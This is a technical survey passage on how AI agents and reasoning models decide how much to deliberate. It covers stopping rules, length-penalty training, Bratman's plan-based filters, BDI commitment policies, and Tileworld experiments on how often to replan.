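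A model may also keep reasoning after the program signals it to stop. At early stopping points, Nguyen and colleagues found signs of continued reasoning in nearly half of Qwen3.5-4B's final answers but almost none of gpt-oss-20b's. These rates are approximate because the signs included not only leftover reasoning markers but also words such as "wait" and "hmm", which can appear in an ordinary answer. A shortened trace can also leave a correct answer poorly supported, which matters if a person has to check it. When another model rated how well each trace justified its answer, the ratings for correct answers on TruthfulQA fell by at least 9.8 points out of 100 with every stopping method rated.

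These comparisons count tokens, not seconds. They also assume that the model can resume after a trial answer without reprocessing the earlier trace. Real savings will be smaller on systems where it cannot.

Stopping rules can also abandon questions the model is unlikely to solve. *Conformal Thinking* (2026) adds a lower confidence threshold to the usual upper one. The model answers when its confidence passes the upper threshold, and the program gives up if confidence stays below the lower one. In one example, Qwen3-8B's confidence on a competition problem rose and fell without reaching the upper threshold, and the lower threshold ended the attempt before the model used more tokens. As with the robot's unsolvable planning problems, one well-timed check on such a question may save more tokens than finely timed stops on questions the model can answer. However, the program may abandon a problem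 just before the model finds the key step.

### Training a model to use fewer tokens

Instead of interrupting the model, a developer can train it to generate shorter traces. De Sabbata and colleagues based their training on Russell and Wefald's value of computation. If x is the question, y the correct answer and z the reasoning, the reward is

R = log π(y | x, z) − log π(y | x) − γ × l(z)

Here π(y | x, z) is the probability that the model gives the correct answer after the reasoning, and π(y | x) is the probability without it. The length of the reasoning in tokens is l(z), and γ is the penalty per token, which they set at 0.1. The training works as follows:

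1. The model generates four pieces of reasoning for each question.
2. The program computes the reward of each and subtracts the average of the four.
3. It keeps those with above-average rewards. It can also discard any that lead to a wrong answer.
4. It trains the original model to reproduce the reasoning it has kept, and starts again with the new model.

Suppose the model has a 20 per cent chance of answering correctly without reasoning. The rewards might be:

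| Length | Chance of the correct answer | Gain in log probability | Length penalty | Reward | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 tokens | 60% | 1.10 | 4 | −2.90 | Yes |
| 50 tokens | 90% | 1.50 | 5 | −3.50 | Yes |
| 100 tokens | 95% | 1.56 | 10 | −8.44 | No |
| 120 tokens | 95% | 1.56 | 12 | −10.44 | No |

The penalty lowers the reward by 1 for every ten tokens, so ten more tokens are worthwhile only if they make the correct answer about 2.7 times as likely. All four rewards are negative, and answering at once would have earned zero, so by the formula the model should have skipped the reasoning. The training does not teach this, because it compares the four pieces of reasoning only with one another. The chance of success without reasoning is the same for all four, so it cancels out when the program subtracts the average. The model can learn to skip reasoning only if some of its attempts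 are already very short.

De Sabbata and colleagues trained two Llama models on questions about science, common sense, arithmetic and logic. They compared the results with those of two other methods. One put worked examples in the prompt, and the other, STaR, trained the model on reasoning of any length that led to a correct answer. They reported accuracy on a rescaled measure.

| Model | Method | Accuracy | Tokens generated |
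|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Worked examples | 34.8% | 262 |
| | STaR | 47.4% | 223 |
| | Value of computation | 50.1% | 171 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Worked examples | 56.4% | 254 |
| | STaR | 61.9% | 215 |
| | Value of computation | 63.5% | 146 |

On the two models, the method used 23 and 32 per cent fewer tokens than STaR, and 35 and 42 per cent fewer than worked examples. The accuracy gains over STaR are within the margin of error. On a broader set of questions that the models had not trained on, the method used 36 and 28 per cent fewer tokens than STaR, but the larger model's accuracy fell from 40.2 to 36.4 per cent. That drop is also within the margin of error, but it suggests that shorter reasoning may not transfer safely to new subjects.

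The models also differed in how much less they reasoned on easy questions, which De Sabbata and colleagues defined as those the model could answer without reasoning. After value-of-computation training, the smaller model's reasoning was 50 per cent shorter on easy questions than on hard ones, compared with 34 per cent after STaR. For the larger model, the figure was 36 per cent with either method, so value-of-computation training reduced its reasoning overall without making it more selective.

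These early results come from models that developers have long since replaced. The Llama models' outputs averaged at most a few hundred tokens, whereas Nguyen and colleagues allowed up to 32,000 per trace. The percentages may not carry over to traces of that length, although the reward itself could.

Later methods use simpler rewards. In 2025, Daman Arora and Andrea Zanette shortened the traces of reasoning models on mathematics by adding a length penalty to the reward for correct answers. S-GRPO, also from 2025, stops traces at random points during training and gives higher rewards for earlier correct answers. Since some early correct answers are lucky guesses, S-GRPO may also reward stopping too soon.

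A length penalty can work better if the developer also rewards good reasoning. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) describes models that answer questions about sound. Without special training, their accuracy fell sharply as reasoning grew longer, and standard reinforcement learning left it erratic. With rewards for the reasoning process, accuracy climbed steadily to 76.5 per cent. Adding a penalty for inefficient reasoning raised the peak slightly, to 77.1 per cent, with much shorter reasoning of about 35 to 40 tokens. The harm from longer reasoning in these models came from how they had learned to reason and was avoidable.

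### Judging the question before reasoning

A router has to predict from the question alone how much reasoning will help. De Sabbata and colleagues' results offer only indirect evidence that a model could do this. Their trained models generated less text on easy questions, but a model can discover that a question is easy while working on it. In Meta's instruction-tuned versions of the same Llama models, reasoning was less than 1 per cent shorter on easy questions than on hard ones.

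A router could use a question's subject, which it can identify without reasoning, to make a reasonable first guess at how long the model should reason. De Sabbata and colleagues cite a review of more than 100 papers, which found that written reasoning helps mainly with mathematics and logic. In their own tests, training shortened the reasoning most on subjects that rely on recalling facts, and least on subjects such as physics and engineering.

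A router should predict the gain from longer reasoning rather than the difficulty of the question. In the example of the three kinds of question, sending the hardest ones to long reasoning would lose 2.6 cents on each, because the model rarely solves them either way. To train the router, a designer should run a sample of questions several times at each effort level and record the gain from the higher level. Several runs are necessary because a single one may reflect luck, as with Grok's puzzles.

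The prediction need not be very accurate. Suppose the router sends only the questions it classifies as middling to long reasoning, and its mistakes are split evenly between the other two kinds. It breaks even if it classifies 40 per cent of questions correctly, only slightly better than guessing. At 80 per cent, it gains 0.9 cents per question (about two-thirds of what a perfect router would gain). If running the router costs more than this gain, the service should use short reasoning for everything.

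## Using a plan to limit later deliberation

A plan can reduce the number of questions an agent has to deliberate about, whereas stopping rules and routers control how much it deliberates about a question it already faces. The philosopher Michael Bratman developed this idea about plans in the 1980s as part of a theory of human intention, and Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, turned it into a design for artificial agents. Planning programs at that time usually worked out the steps to a goal as if the world would not change in the meantime. Decision theory provided ways to compare options that someone had already listed. The 1988 design combines working out steps with comparing options, and uses the agent's existing plans to limit both.

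### How a plan saves reasoning

Suppose a lecturer decides to attend a meeting this afternoon. Her next problem is then how to get there. The decision also rules out options that would keep her away, so she need not consider them. And she can plan the rest of the day on the assumption that she will be at the meeting.

Bratman, in *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), gives two reasons for deciding in advance. There may be little time to deliberate at the moment of action, and other people need to know what to expect. In his example, he intends to fly home on Sunday and to see a friend that afternoon. The afternoon limousine to the airport would clash with seeing the friend, so he only has to compare a taxi with the bus. His wife can also arrange to meet his flight.

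A plan saves reasoning only if it is fairly stable. If the lecturer reconsidered the meeting every few minutes, she would also have to reconsider everything she had arranged around it.

### Partial but coherent plans

An agent that keeps to its plans should avoid planning details too early, because it cannot foresee everything that will change. Suppose the delivery robot spends 10 seconds working out each of ten routes before its shift. If half are out of date by the time it needs them, it has wasted 50 seconds. It could instead commit to the ten deliveries and choose each route when it sets off.

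Bratman and colleagues distinguish two ways a plan can be partial. It can leave some periods of time empty, or it can fix an end and leave the means open. For example, a lecturer may decide to buy a book on her way back from a lecture without choosing a route or a way to pay. Leaving the means open avoids needless conflicts between her plans. If she intends to spend all her cash at lunch, she can still consistently plan to buy the book, as long as she doesn't plan to pay for it in cash.

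The agent must still work out the means to its ends in time, which Bratman and colleagues call means-end coherence. The lecturer can choose her route when she leaves the lecture hall, but she has to decide whether to bring a bank card before she leaves home. The agent therefore needs a way to notice that a gap in its plan is becoming urgent, and one that takes little computation. The 1988 paper leaves this to later designers.

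Recent work on language models that operate websites gives some support for leaving details until later. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026), agents revised their plans after exploring a site. Perfect matches with human plans fell from 60.6 to 56.1 per cent for plans in ordinary language, and from 67.7 to 59.0 per cent for plans in a formal planning language. But the agents completed more of their subgoals with the revised plans, which suggests these suited the sites better. Part of the gain may come from having a second attempt.

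### One option's path through the architecture

The 1988 design, which researchers later named IRMA, stores the agent's beliefs, its desires, a set of recipes for getting things done, and the plans it has adopted. Suppose the lecturer is such an agent and has decided to read a certain book today. The lecturer could borrow it, but the library lends books only during the meeting.

1. The means-end reasoner looks for ways to complete existing plans. Since the plan to read the book lacks a means, it proposes borrowing a copy from the library or buying one at the bookshop.
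2. The compatibility filter compares each option with the agent's plans. Buying the book on the way back from the lecture fits. Borrowing it would mean missing the meeting, so the filter blocks that option.
3. The filter override works in parallel and looks for conditions that justify reopening a plan. Suppose one such condition is a saving of more than $50. If the book costs $20, the override does not fire, and the agent gives borrowing no further thought.
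4. The deliberation process weighs the surviving options against one another. Only buying is left, so the agent adopts it as an intention. The means-end reasoner then has a new problem, which is how to pay.

If the book costs $80, the price triggers the override, and the agent deliberates about whether to borrow the book or attend the meeting. It may still choose the meeting.

A fifth component, the opportunity analyser, responds to changes the agent notices in its surroundings by proposing options that no existing plan calls for. If the agent sees a poster for a talk that evening, for example, the analyser can propose going, and this option goes through the same filter.

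A plan may also become impossible. If the bookshop turns out to be closed, the agent gives up buying the book there but still intends to read it. That intention again lacks a means, so the means-end reasoner searches for another. If the abandoned plan was not part of a larger one, the agent may still have the desire that led to it, and may act on that desire when an opportunity arises.

### Leaky and clogged filters

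The filter has to take much less computation than deliberation, or there would be no point in having it. Suppose the robot hears of 20 possible extra errands during a shift and needs 10 seconds to deliberate about each. Sixteen clash with its plans, but changing the plan for either of two of those would save 30 seconds. The filter and the override each take 0.1 seconds per errand. The override reopens three of the sixteen, including the two good ones. The table gives the time lost in seconds:

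| Design | Checking | Deliberating | Savings missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate about every errand | 0 | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| Filter only | 2 | 40 | 60 | 102 |
| Filter and override | 4 | 70 | 0 | 74 |

A quick filter will make mistakes. Bratman and colleagues call a filter leaky if it sometimes lets through options that are incompatible with the agent's plans, and clogged if it sometimes blocks options that are compatible. They suggest a filter that checks only for unsuitable overlaps in time and place, because a program can check many such cases in polynomial time. This filter would be leaky for a robot with a small battery, because it would let through two errands at different times even if the robot could not complete both on one charge. A filter that compared only times would also be clogged, because it would block picking up a parcel from a corridor while the robot was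 driving through it on another errand.

A robot with a leaky filter wastes time deliberating about errands it cannot fit in, or accepts one and later has to abandon another. A robot with a clogged filter turns down errands it could have done, and may drive past a waiting parcel with an empty tray. This fault is harder to notice because the robot's records do not show a blocked errand as a failure. To find such errors, the designer can save a sample of blocked errands and run a slower, more thorough check on them while the robot charges.

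The override only partly makes up for a filter that blocks errands it should let through. If the override reopens one of these errands, the robot compares it with its current plan as if it had to choose between them, when it could have done both.

### When not reconsidering is right

Bratman and colleagues describe five situations that can arise when an agent considers a new option. In one, the option is compatible with the agent's plans and goes straight to deliberation. In the other four, the option is incompatible. If it triggers the override, the agent deliberates and either changes its plan or keeps it. If it doesn't, the agent keeps its plan without deliberating, whether or not deliberation would have changed it. The table has six rows because it splits the case where deliberation would have changed the plan in two, according to whether the gain would have been larger or smaller than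 the effort of deliberating. In the examples, a robot called Rosie has come to repair a computer display and has brought a replacement picture tube.

| Does the override fire? | Result if Rosie deliberates | What Rosie finds | Is deliberating worthwhile? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Changes the plan for a large gain | The display only needs its contrast turned up | Yes |
| Yes | Changes the plan for a small gain | Repairing the old tube is slightly better, but comparing repair with replacement is complicated | No |
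| Yes | Keeps the plan | The old tube is repairable but likely to fail again soon | No |
| No | Keeps the plan | A spare tube on site is worse than the one Rosie brought | No |
| No | Changes the plan for a gain above the cost | The spare is slightly better and the comparison is easy | Yes |
| No | Changes the plan for a gain below the cost | The spare is slightly better, but comparing the tubes would displace important work | No |

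In the last row, Rosie fits the worse tube even though deliberation would have led it to choose the better one. Suppose the better tube would save 2 minutes of maintenance, but comparing the tubes takes 5 minutes. Rosie would then lose 3 minutes overall by comparing them and changing its plan. Bratman and colleagues therefore do not count this outcome against the robot's design.

The philosopher Donald Davidson compared an intention to an interim report, based on what the agent currently believes. In his view, an agent has no general reason to act on an intention once those beliefs turn out to be wrong. Bratman replies that this overlooks the effort of reconsidering. An agent builds other plans around an intention, so reopening it can require checking all of those plans and finding new means.

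An agent cannot work this out afresh each time, because that would also take deliberation. Bratman therefore judges the agent's habits of reconsidering by their long-term results. He considers it reasonable to keep an intention if doing so comes from a reasonable habit. This resembles bounded optimality, which judges whole programs, and it faces Thorstad's objection that a good policy can still produce a bad decision. For example, in the fifth row of the table, Rosie should have compared the tubes, even if its override works well on average.

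No override can avoid every case of wasted deliberation or missed opportunity. An override that triggered deliberation only when it would lead to a worthwhile change would already have to identify that change, and the agent could then adopt it without deliberating. Cariani, in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, likewise concludes that the override has to be an imperfect predictor of what deliberation would decide. Making it more sensitive reduces missed opportunities but increases wasted deliberation. Later experiments with bold and cautious agents measured how the best balance depends on the environment.

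### The belief-desire-intention loop

Agents that store beliefs, desires and intentions separately became known as BDI agents. Rao and Georgeff, in *BDI Agents* (1995), justify the separate store of intentions by comparing two ways of handling a change that happens while the agent is carrying out its chosen actions. Decision theory requires the agent to choose again, which takes time and may have to start over if something else changes. An ordinary computer program runs to the end whatever happens, and may by then be pursuing something impossible. An agent that stores its current choice can keep to it and reconsider only after significant changes. Rao and Georgeff's control loop works as follows:

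1. Read the queue of recent events and generate options.
2. Deliberate about the options and select some of them.
3. Add the selected options to the intentions.
4. If an intention calls for a simple action now, perform it.
5. Add new external events to the queue.
6. Drop desires and intentions that the agent has fulfilled.
7. Drop desires and intentions that have become impossible, then return to step 1.

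The agent deliberates on every cycle of the loop, so any saving depends on how many options step 1 produces. In PRS, one of the first working BDI systems, each recipe lists an event that triggers it and a condition that must hold before the agent can use it. PRS finds options by matching events to recipes instead of searching through possible actions. It stores each intention as a stack, with the overall plan at the bottom and the current subplan on top. Rao and Georgeff warn that the general version of the loop is not a practical program, because it requires logical proofs that no algorithm can always find.

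### Three kinds of commitment

Rao and Georgeff define a commitment by what the agent keeps to and when it gives up. They describe three policies for giving up. A blindly committed agent refuses any change to its beliefs or desires that conflicts with its commitment. A single-minded agent accepts changes to its beliefs and drops the commitment if they require it. An open-minded agent also drops it if its desires change. Suppose the robot has committed to delivering a parcel to the fourth floor:

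| What happens | Blind | Single-minded | Open-minded |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot delivers the parcel | Stops | Stops | Stops |
| The only lift breaks down | Keeps trying | Gives up | Gives up |
| The robot no longer has any desire to deliver the parcel | Keeps trying | Keeps trying | Gives up |

None of the three policies makes the robot give up just because a quicker route has opened. Rao and Georgeff illustrate this with OASIS, an air-traffic system then on trial at Sydney airport. One of its agents calculated the best landing order and committed to it single-mindedly, keeping that order until all the aircraft had landed or it no longer believed the next one could arrive on time. Under classical decision theory, any change in the wind would have required a new calculation, even if every aircraft could still meet its landing time.

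The three policies differ in practice only if the agent learns about changes. Rao and Georgeff assume that the agent can detect potentially significant changes instantly. If the robot discovers that the lift is broken only when it gets there, a single-minded robot wastes the same journey as a blindly committed one.

Cohen and Levesque had already given a logical definition of commitment, based on persistent goals, in *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990). An agent has a persistent goal p if it wants p to become true, believes that p is not true now, and will keep the goal until it believes either that p is true or that p never will be. They define an intention to act as a special kind of persistent goal.

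An agent committed in this way would continue a delivery even after the recipient had cancelled it. Cohen and Levesque therefore also define a relativised commitment, which lets the agent drop the goal if it comes to believe that a further condition is false, such as the recipient still wanting the parcel. Rao and Georgeff's 1991 paper *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* calls the version without this condition fanatical. In the 1995 terminology, such an agent is single-minded, since it gives up on goals it believes impossible. Some teaching material uses "fanatical" to mean blind instead, so a designer should check when the agent drops its goals rather than rely on the name.

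### Would an ideal agent need commitment?

An agent that could deliberate instantly and without using any resources could recalculate the best action at every moment and switch whenever its plan was no longer best. Resisting reconsideration could only make it do worse, so the objection holds for such an agent.

A limited agent also has no need for a separate filter if its decisions are easy enough. In the 20-errand example, deliberating about every errand is quicker than using the filter and override if each deliberation takes less than about 0.3 seconds. Cariani accepts that a separate filter is unnecessary when computing power is effectively unlimited for the task. But he doubts that this will be true of open-ended tasks, such as deciding when to change the subject of a conversation or how to finish a partly written script.

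Coordination, Bratman's second reason for planning, does not depend only on the agent's own limits. Suppose a robot announces that it will use the corridor, so a second robot takes the lobby. Switching to the lobby would save the first robot 10 seconds but delay the second by 40. An ideal robot that valued both robots' time would work this out and stay in the corridor without being committed to the plan. A limited robot can reach the same result by not reopening the question, and the second robot can rely on the announcement without repeating the first robot's calculations. *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (2026) represents such effects as a penalty for changing a plan. An agent that expects its own preferences to change may have a further reason to bind itself, however fast it can think.

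Some philosophers also object that intentions are just combinations of beliefs and desires. Cariani answers that a designer need not settle this, because stored plans serve a distinct function in the program either way.

### Language-model agents with explicit plans

A language-model agent can write a plan and then choose each action by generating more text. Including the plan in the model's input does not guarantee that the next action will follow it. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026), a review that compares such agents with older designs, examines an agent that can revise its plan after reflecting on what has happened. According to the review, this agent has no lasting record of its intentions and no explicit rules for when to continue, suspend or abandon them.

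The agent in *Use and Disuse* (2026) keeps a stack of intentions, much as PRS did. Each intention has a reason and a completion condition. It succeeds when the agent achieves its purpose and fails when the agent can no longer pursue it, which closely matches the conditions for ending a persistent goal. A failed attempt alone does not end the intention, and the agent adds the recovery to the stack as a new sub-purpose.

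*Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) deals with intentions to act later. Its agent stores each objective with an optional condition for acting on it, a note of whether it recurs, and references to the observations behind it. An unresolved intention stays stored even if nobody mentions it again. The controller also keeps the linked observations when it deletes old ones to save space.

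*From Plan to Action* (Hirzel and Jabbarvand, 2026), the largest test of what a plan contributes, analysed 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a program that uses a language model to fix reported faults in code. The runs covered four models and eight variations of the plan. The agents fixed more faults with the standard plan than with none. Without a plan, they fell back on routines from their training, which were often incomplete or unsuited to the task. Regular reminders of the plan made them stray from it less and succeed more often, but a poor plan was worse than no plan. Commitment therefore helps only if the plan is good enough, and an agent that is better at following plans also follows bad ones more closely.

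*Bridging Thought and Action* (2026) reports a smaller test that separates the effect of storing a plan from the effect of enforcing it. A simulated robot worked with no explicit plan, with a stored plan that did not restrict its choice of tools, or with a stored plan that did. Storing the plan gave the most consistent gains across language models, and the paper describes the restriction as critical for long navigation tasks with several stages. The restriction resembles a compatibility filter because it keeps the model from choosing tools that do not fit the plan.

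*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) also finds that execution matters. In the baseline, a model wrote a plan and then chose its actions one at a time. In the alternative, the model declared one of four kinds of plan, and a fixed program passed the task to an executor built for that kind. The success rate rose from 48 to 92 per cent on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, and from 36 to 44 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults. These results do not show that commitment alone caused the gain, because the executors also differ in ways other than how strictly they follow a plan. The models also did not reliably choose the best kind of plan for a task.

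Bratman originally claimed that plans save deliberation. A higher success rate does not show this, so a designer has to measure computation as well as results. *ELHPlan* (2025), which presents a planner for teams of robots that ties each chain of actions to an explicit intention, shows that reducing computation can worsen results. With two agents on simulated household tasks, switching off the part that revises plans before they fail cut token use by 52 per cent, but the tasks took 44 per cent more simulated steps.

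## Deciding how often to reconsider a plan

How often an agent should reconsider its plan depends mainly on how much planning costs and how quickly plans go out of date.

### The best interval between plans

Suppose each new plan costs p, and an action loses d in value for every step of the plan's age. The first action of a new plan loses nothing, the next loses d, the one after that loses 2d, and so on. If the agent replans every k steps, its average cost per step is

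p/k + d(k − 1)/2

This is lowest when

k = √(2p/d)

If p is 4 and d is 0.5, the best interval is √16 = 4 steps:

| Steps between plans | Planning cost per step | Loss per step from the plan's age | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 0 | 4.00 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 0.25 | 2.25 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.75 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 1.75 | 2.25 |
| 16 | 0.25 | 3.75 | 4.00 |

Replanning every 16 steps is as bad as replanning at every step, but small errors in the interval matter little. Intervals of 3 and 5 steps give losses of 1.83 and 1.80. The best interval follows a square root, so it only doubles if planning takes four times as much computation, and only halves if plans go out of date four times as fast.

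A cautious agent, which reconsiders at every step, is best if d is at least as large as p. A bold agent, which reconsiders only when it finishes its plan, is best if the formula gives an interval at least as long as the plan. Cariani would rather call bold agents stubborn, because changing one's plans can also be bold.

A designer can estimate d from recorded trips by measuring how much longer the next stretch takes with an old plan than with a new one. Suppose the delivery robot loses 0.8 seconds per stretch for every junction it has passed since it last planned, so d = 0.8. If a new search takes 10 seconds, the robot should replan every √(2 × 10/0.8) = 5 junctions.

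The formula assumes that plans get worse gradually, but many plans remain good until something specific goes wrong. Suppose that after each step there is a 5 per cent chance that the agent's target disappears. The agent loses 1 point for every step it takes towards a missing target and 4 points each time it replans. If it replans at fixed intervals, it does best replanning every 16 steps, and loses an average of 0.55 points per step. If it replans only when it sees that the target has gone, it loses an average of 0.05 × 4 = 0.2 points per step. This requires checking the target at every step, but the agent still does better if it loses less than 0.35 points per check.

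### Tests in Tileworld

Most experiments on how often to replan use Tileworld, a simulated world that Martha Pollack and Marc Ringuette introduced in 1990 as an abstract version of a robot delivering messages in an office. The agent moves around a grid with obstacles and earns points by pushing tiles into holes. New holes keep appearing, so the agent has to decide whether to keep working on the hole it has chosen or switch to another.

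Pollack and Ringuette gave their agent a way to estimate what each hole was worth for the effort:

LV(h) = score(h) / (dist(a, h) + Σ 2 × dist(h, tᵢ))

Here dist(a, h) is the distance from the agent to the hole. The sum covers the tiles needed to fill the hole, and each tile's distance from the hole counts twice because the agent has to fetch the tile and bring it back. A 12-point hole 4 steps away that needs two tiles, each 2 steps from the hole, has a value of 12/(4 + 4 + 4) = 1. A 20-point hole 10 steps away that needs three tiles, each 5 steps from the hole, has a value of 0.5.

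To avoid making this calculation for every new hole, the agent used a filter override that compared only the scores. It reconsidered if a new hole was worth more than the current one by a set number of points. Lowering that number made the agent more cautious.

Later researchers removed the tiles, so the agent scores by walking to a hole. In this simpler version, the agent sees the whole grid instantly and plans a path to one hole at a time. Dynamism is the number of steps the world advances for each step the agent takes. Effectiveness is the agent's score divided by the points available.

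In 1991, David Kinny and Michael Georgeff used the simplified Tileworld to compare agents that replanned after every step, after every four steps, or only at the end of a plan (the "bold" agent). They varied how long planning took and how fast the world changed. The bold agent lost its lead only when planning took little time and the world changed quickly. This agrees with the square-root formula, in which both conditions shorten the best interval between replanning.

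That bold agent did not notice changes and would keep walking towards a hole that had disappeared. Kinny and Georgeff also tested a bold agent that replanned as soon as its target vanished, and it beat the more cautious agents throughout. Like the agent that watches its target in the example above, it planned rarely but did not waste steps on a hole that was gone. It could still miss a nearer hole that appeared on the way.

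### Letting the agent set its own commitment

Kinny and Georgeff fixed each agent's policy before the run. In *Principles of Intention Reconsideration* (2001), Schut and Wooldridge let the agent decide during the run, using Russell and Wefald's method of valuing computations. At every step, the agent chooses between deliberating and taking the next action in its plan. In Tileworld, it keeps its plan if

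distance to its hole < (average distance to all squares) / (number of new holes since it last deliberated)

Suppose the average distance is 9 steps. An agent 5 steps from its hole continues if one new hole has appeared, because 5 is less than 9. If two have appeared, it deliberates, because 5 is more than 9/2, or 4.5. At 2 steps from its hole, it continues until five new holes have appeared.

The agent estimates the number of new holes, rather than counting them, from the time since it last deliberated and the average rate at which holes appear. The rule therefore works like a timer that runs out sooner when the agent is far from its hole.

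Schut and Wooldridge compared this adaptive agent with a bold and a cautious one on a 20×20 grid. A new hole appeared every 60 to 240 steps of world time and lasted for 240 to 960. They varied dynamism from 1 to 80, set the planning time at 0, 1, 2 or 4 steps, and ran 25 trials of 15,000 time steps each. An average hole lasted for 600 of the agent's steps at a dynamism of 1, but only 7.5 at a dynamism of 80, often too few for the agent to reach it.

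When planning took no time, the bold agent beat the cautious one at low dynamism. The cautious agent did better once dynamism passed about 28, the level at which an average hole lasted about 21 of the agent's steps. The adaptive agent beat both at every level of dynamism.

When planning took no time, the bold agent did better than the cautious one in slow worlds. This is odd, because replanning when nothing has changed should lead the agent to the same hole and lose nothing. Schut and Wooldridge explain that it is better to keep a plan when the world is unlikely to change, but that doesn't account for why replanning would do worse. The cautious agent may have switched back and forth between equally near holes, or the simulation may have counted time for choosing a hole even when planning a path to it took none.

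As planning took longer, the cautious agent's effectiveness fell most, because it made a new plan after every step. With a planning time of 4, the adaptive and bold agents were about equally effective. The adaptive agent made far fewer moves, which Schut and Wooldridge consider an advantage. That would matter for a robot if moving used much more energy than planning. But an agent that spends more time planning has less time to move, so fewer moves do not necessarily mean it used its time better.

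### Why slower planning reduced commitment

Schut and Wooldridge measured commitment as (k − 1)/(n − 1), where n is the number of actions in a plan and k is the number the agent performs before replanning. An agent that replaces a nine-action plan after three actions has a commitment of 2/8 = 0.25. Commitment is always 0 for a cautious agent and 1 for a bold one.

The adaptive agent's commitment fell when dynamism rose, as the square-root formula predicts. But it also fell when planning took longer, although the formula and the 1991 results both suggest that the agent should then have kept its plans for longer.

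The simple model does not support Schut and Wooldridge's explanation, which is that more happens in the world during a longer planning period, so replanning sooner becomes more attractive. If planning takes 4 steps, every plan is 4 steps old when the agent begins to follow it. With a d of 0.5, this adds 2 to the loss at every step, however often the agent replans, so the best interval is still 4 steps.

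A more likely explanation is that the agent's rule doesn't subtract planning time. Planning time affects the decision only by increasing the estimated number of new holes, which makes the agent deliberate sooner. Suppose a new hole appears every 5 steps, the average distance stays at 9, and the agent sets off for a hole 15 steps away.

| Planning time | Steps taken before the agent reconsiders | Distance left | Expected new holes | Average distance / new holes |
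|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 steps | 5 | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| 4 steps | 1 | 14 | 1 | 9 |

The agent reconsiders its plan after five steps when planning takes no time, but after only one step when planning takes four steps, even though replacing the plan then takes longer.

The adaptive agent had a clear lead over the fully committed bold agent when planning took no time, but the bold agent caught up as planning slowed and the adaptive agent became less committed. This suggests that agents should replan less often when planning is slow, so the fall in commitment is not evidence for replanning more often. The result fits Kinny and Georgeff's finding that longer planning times favour bold agents.

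The rule also underestimates how far away the nearest new hole is likely to be. For an agent in the middle of the grid, the average distance to a square is about 6.7 steps. If four new holes appear at random, the nearest is about 4 steps away on average, but the rule divides the average distance by four, which gives 1.7. The error grows with the number of new holes, so the agent is most likely to reconsider needlessly when it last deliberated a long time ago.

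### Comparing the agent with better policies

These experiments compare agents only with one another, so even the best of them may be far from the best possible. Simari and Parsons, in *On Approximating the Best Decision for an Autonomous Agent*, tried to measure the gap by treating Tileworld as a Markov decision process. On an n×n grid, the agent can be on any of n² squares, and each square may or may not contain a hole. The number of states is therefore

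n² × 2^(n²)

Simari and Parsons put the limit for computing the best policy directly at a 4×4 or 5×5 grid. A 4×4 grid has about a million states, a 5×5 grid about 839 million, and the 20×20 grid about 10^123.

For larger grids they used approximations. In one kind, the agent plans as if only the nearest one, two or three holes existed. In another, it combines four overlapping 4×4 grids, with itself at the centre, and takes the most promising of the four resulting actions. The approximations did better than an adaptive agent with beliefs, desires and intentions on a 7×7 grid, but worse on a 20×20 grid.

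The result on the small grid shows that the adaptive agent missed points it could have scored. Part of the loss may come from how the agent chooses holes rather than how often it reconsiders. In one of Simari and Parsons's examples, two holes are equally near, but one lies beside a group of others. An agent that considers only distance can't tell which is better, however often it reconsiders.

In a 2015 paper, van Zee and Icard gave the agent a policy for the whole grid instead of a path to one hole. The agent can either think, by computing a new policy, or act on its current one, and the aim is to learn when to do each, given how the environment behaves. If something pushes the agent off its route, it doesn't need to replan, because its policy already specifies an action for the new square. It needs a new policy only when the world changes, for example when a goal moves.

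### Is this metareasoning?

Schut and Wooldridge describe their agent's decision as metareasoning because the agent compares the value of acting with the value of deliberating. Cariani doubts that their rule measures either value well. The rule leaves out how many points the holes are worth and how close the new ones are. The right measures may also depend on the task, for instance if the agent has to reach a certain number of points as soon as possible.

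Cariani's main objection is that the agent only performs a simple test on its environment. This test is not metareasoning if metareasoning requires a dedicated module for reasoning about reasoning. But if the term covers any process that decides whether to deliberate, it applies to every rule for reconsidering plans and is of little use in designing one.

Schut and Wooldridge include the time cost from Russell and Wefald's formula in their general model but leave it out of their Tileworld rule, so slow planning did not discourage their agent from replanning. Following the theory more closely would have improved the rule, whether or not the result counted as metareasoning.

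Cariani rejects two other approaches. He finds reconsidering at fixed intervals too crude, because the decision should depend on what has changed and not just on how much time has passed. The second approach is to compare each new option's overall desirability with the current plan's. This would work for any task, but it could take almost as much computation as the deliberation it is supposed to avoid.

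His own proposal uses what he calls known determinants. These are factors that affect how desirable an option is and that the agent can assess at little or no cost. The agent reconsiders if a new option is much better on at least one of them:

dᵢ(new option) − dᵢ(current plan) > τᵢ

Here dᵢ is the option's rating on factor i, and τᵢ is the threshold for that factor. The agent compares the new option only with its current answer to the same question, such as which hole to fill. If the plan leaves a question open, the agent settles it by ordinary deliberation when it becomes relevant. Pollack and Ringuette's override is a special case in which points are the only factor.

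Suppose an agent is heading for a 5-point hole 10 steps away. It reconsiders if a new hole is worth over 3 points more or is over 6 steps nearer.

| New hole | Points per step | Does the agent reconsider? | Should it switch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 points, 8 steps away | 1.13 | Yes | Yes |
| 9 points, 30 steps away | 0.30 | Yes | No |
| 1 point, 3 steps away | 0.33 | Yes | No |
| 7 points, 5 steps away | 1.40 | No | Yes |
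| 6 points, 15 steps away | 0.40 | No | No |

The agent ignores the best hole in the table because that hole is only moderately better on each factor. Cariani recognises that an opportunity can fall below every threshold, and suggests describing the agent's goals in more detail so that some factor captures the opportunity. In this example, adding points per step as a factor would solve the problem. But each added factor takes more computation and makes the test more like full deliberation. Cariani calls for simulations that compare his proposal with the alternatives, which would show how often missing such opportunities matters.

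### How often language models should plan

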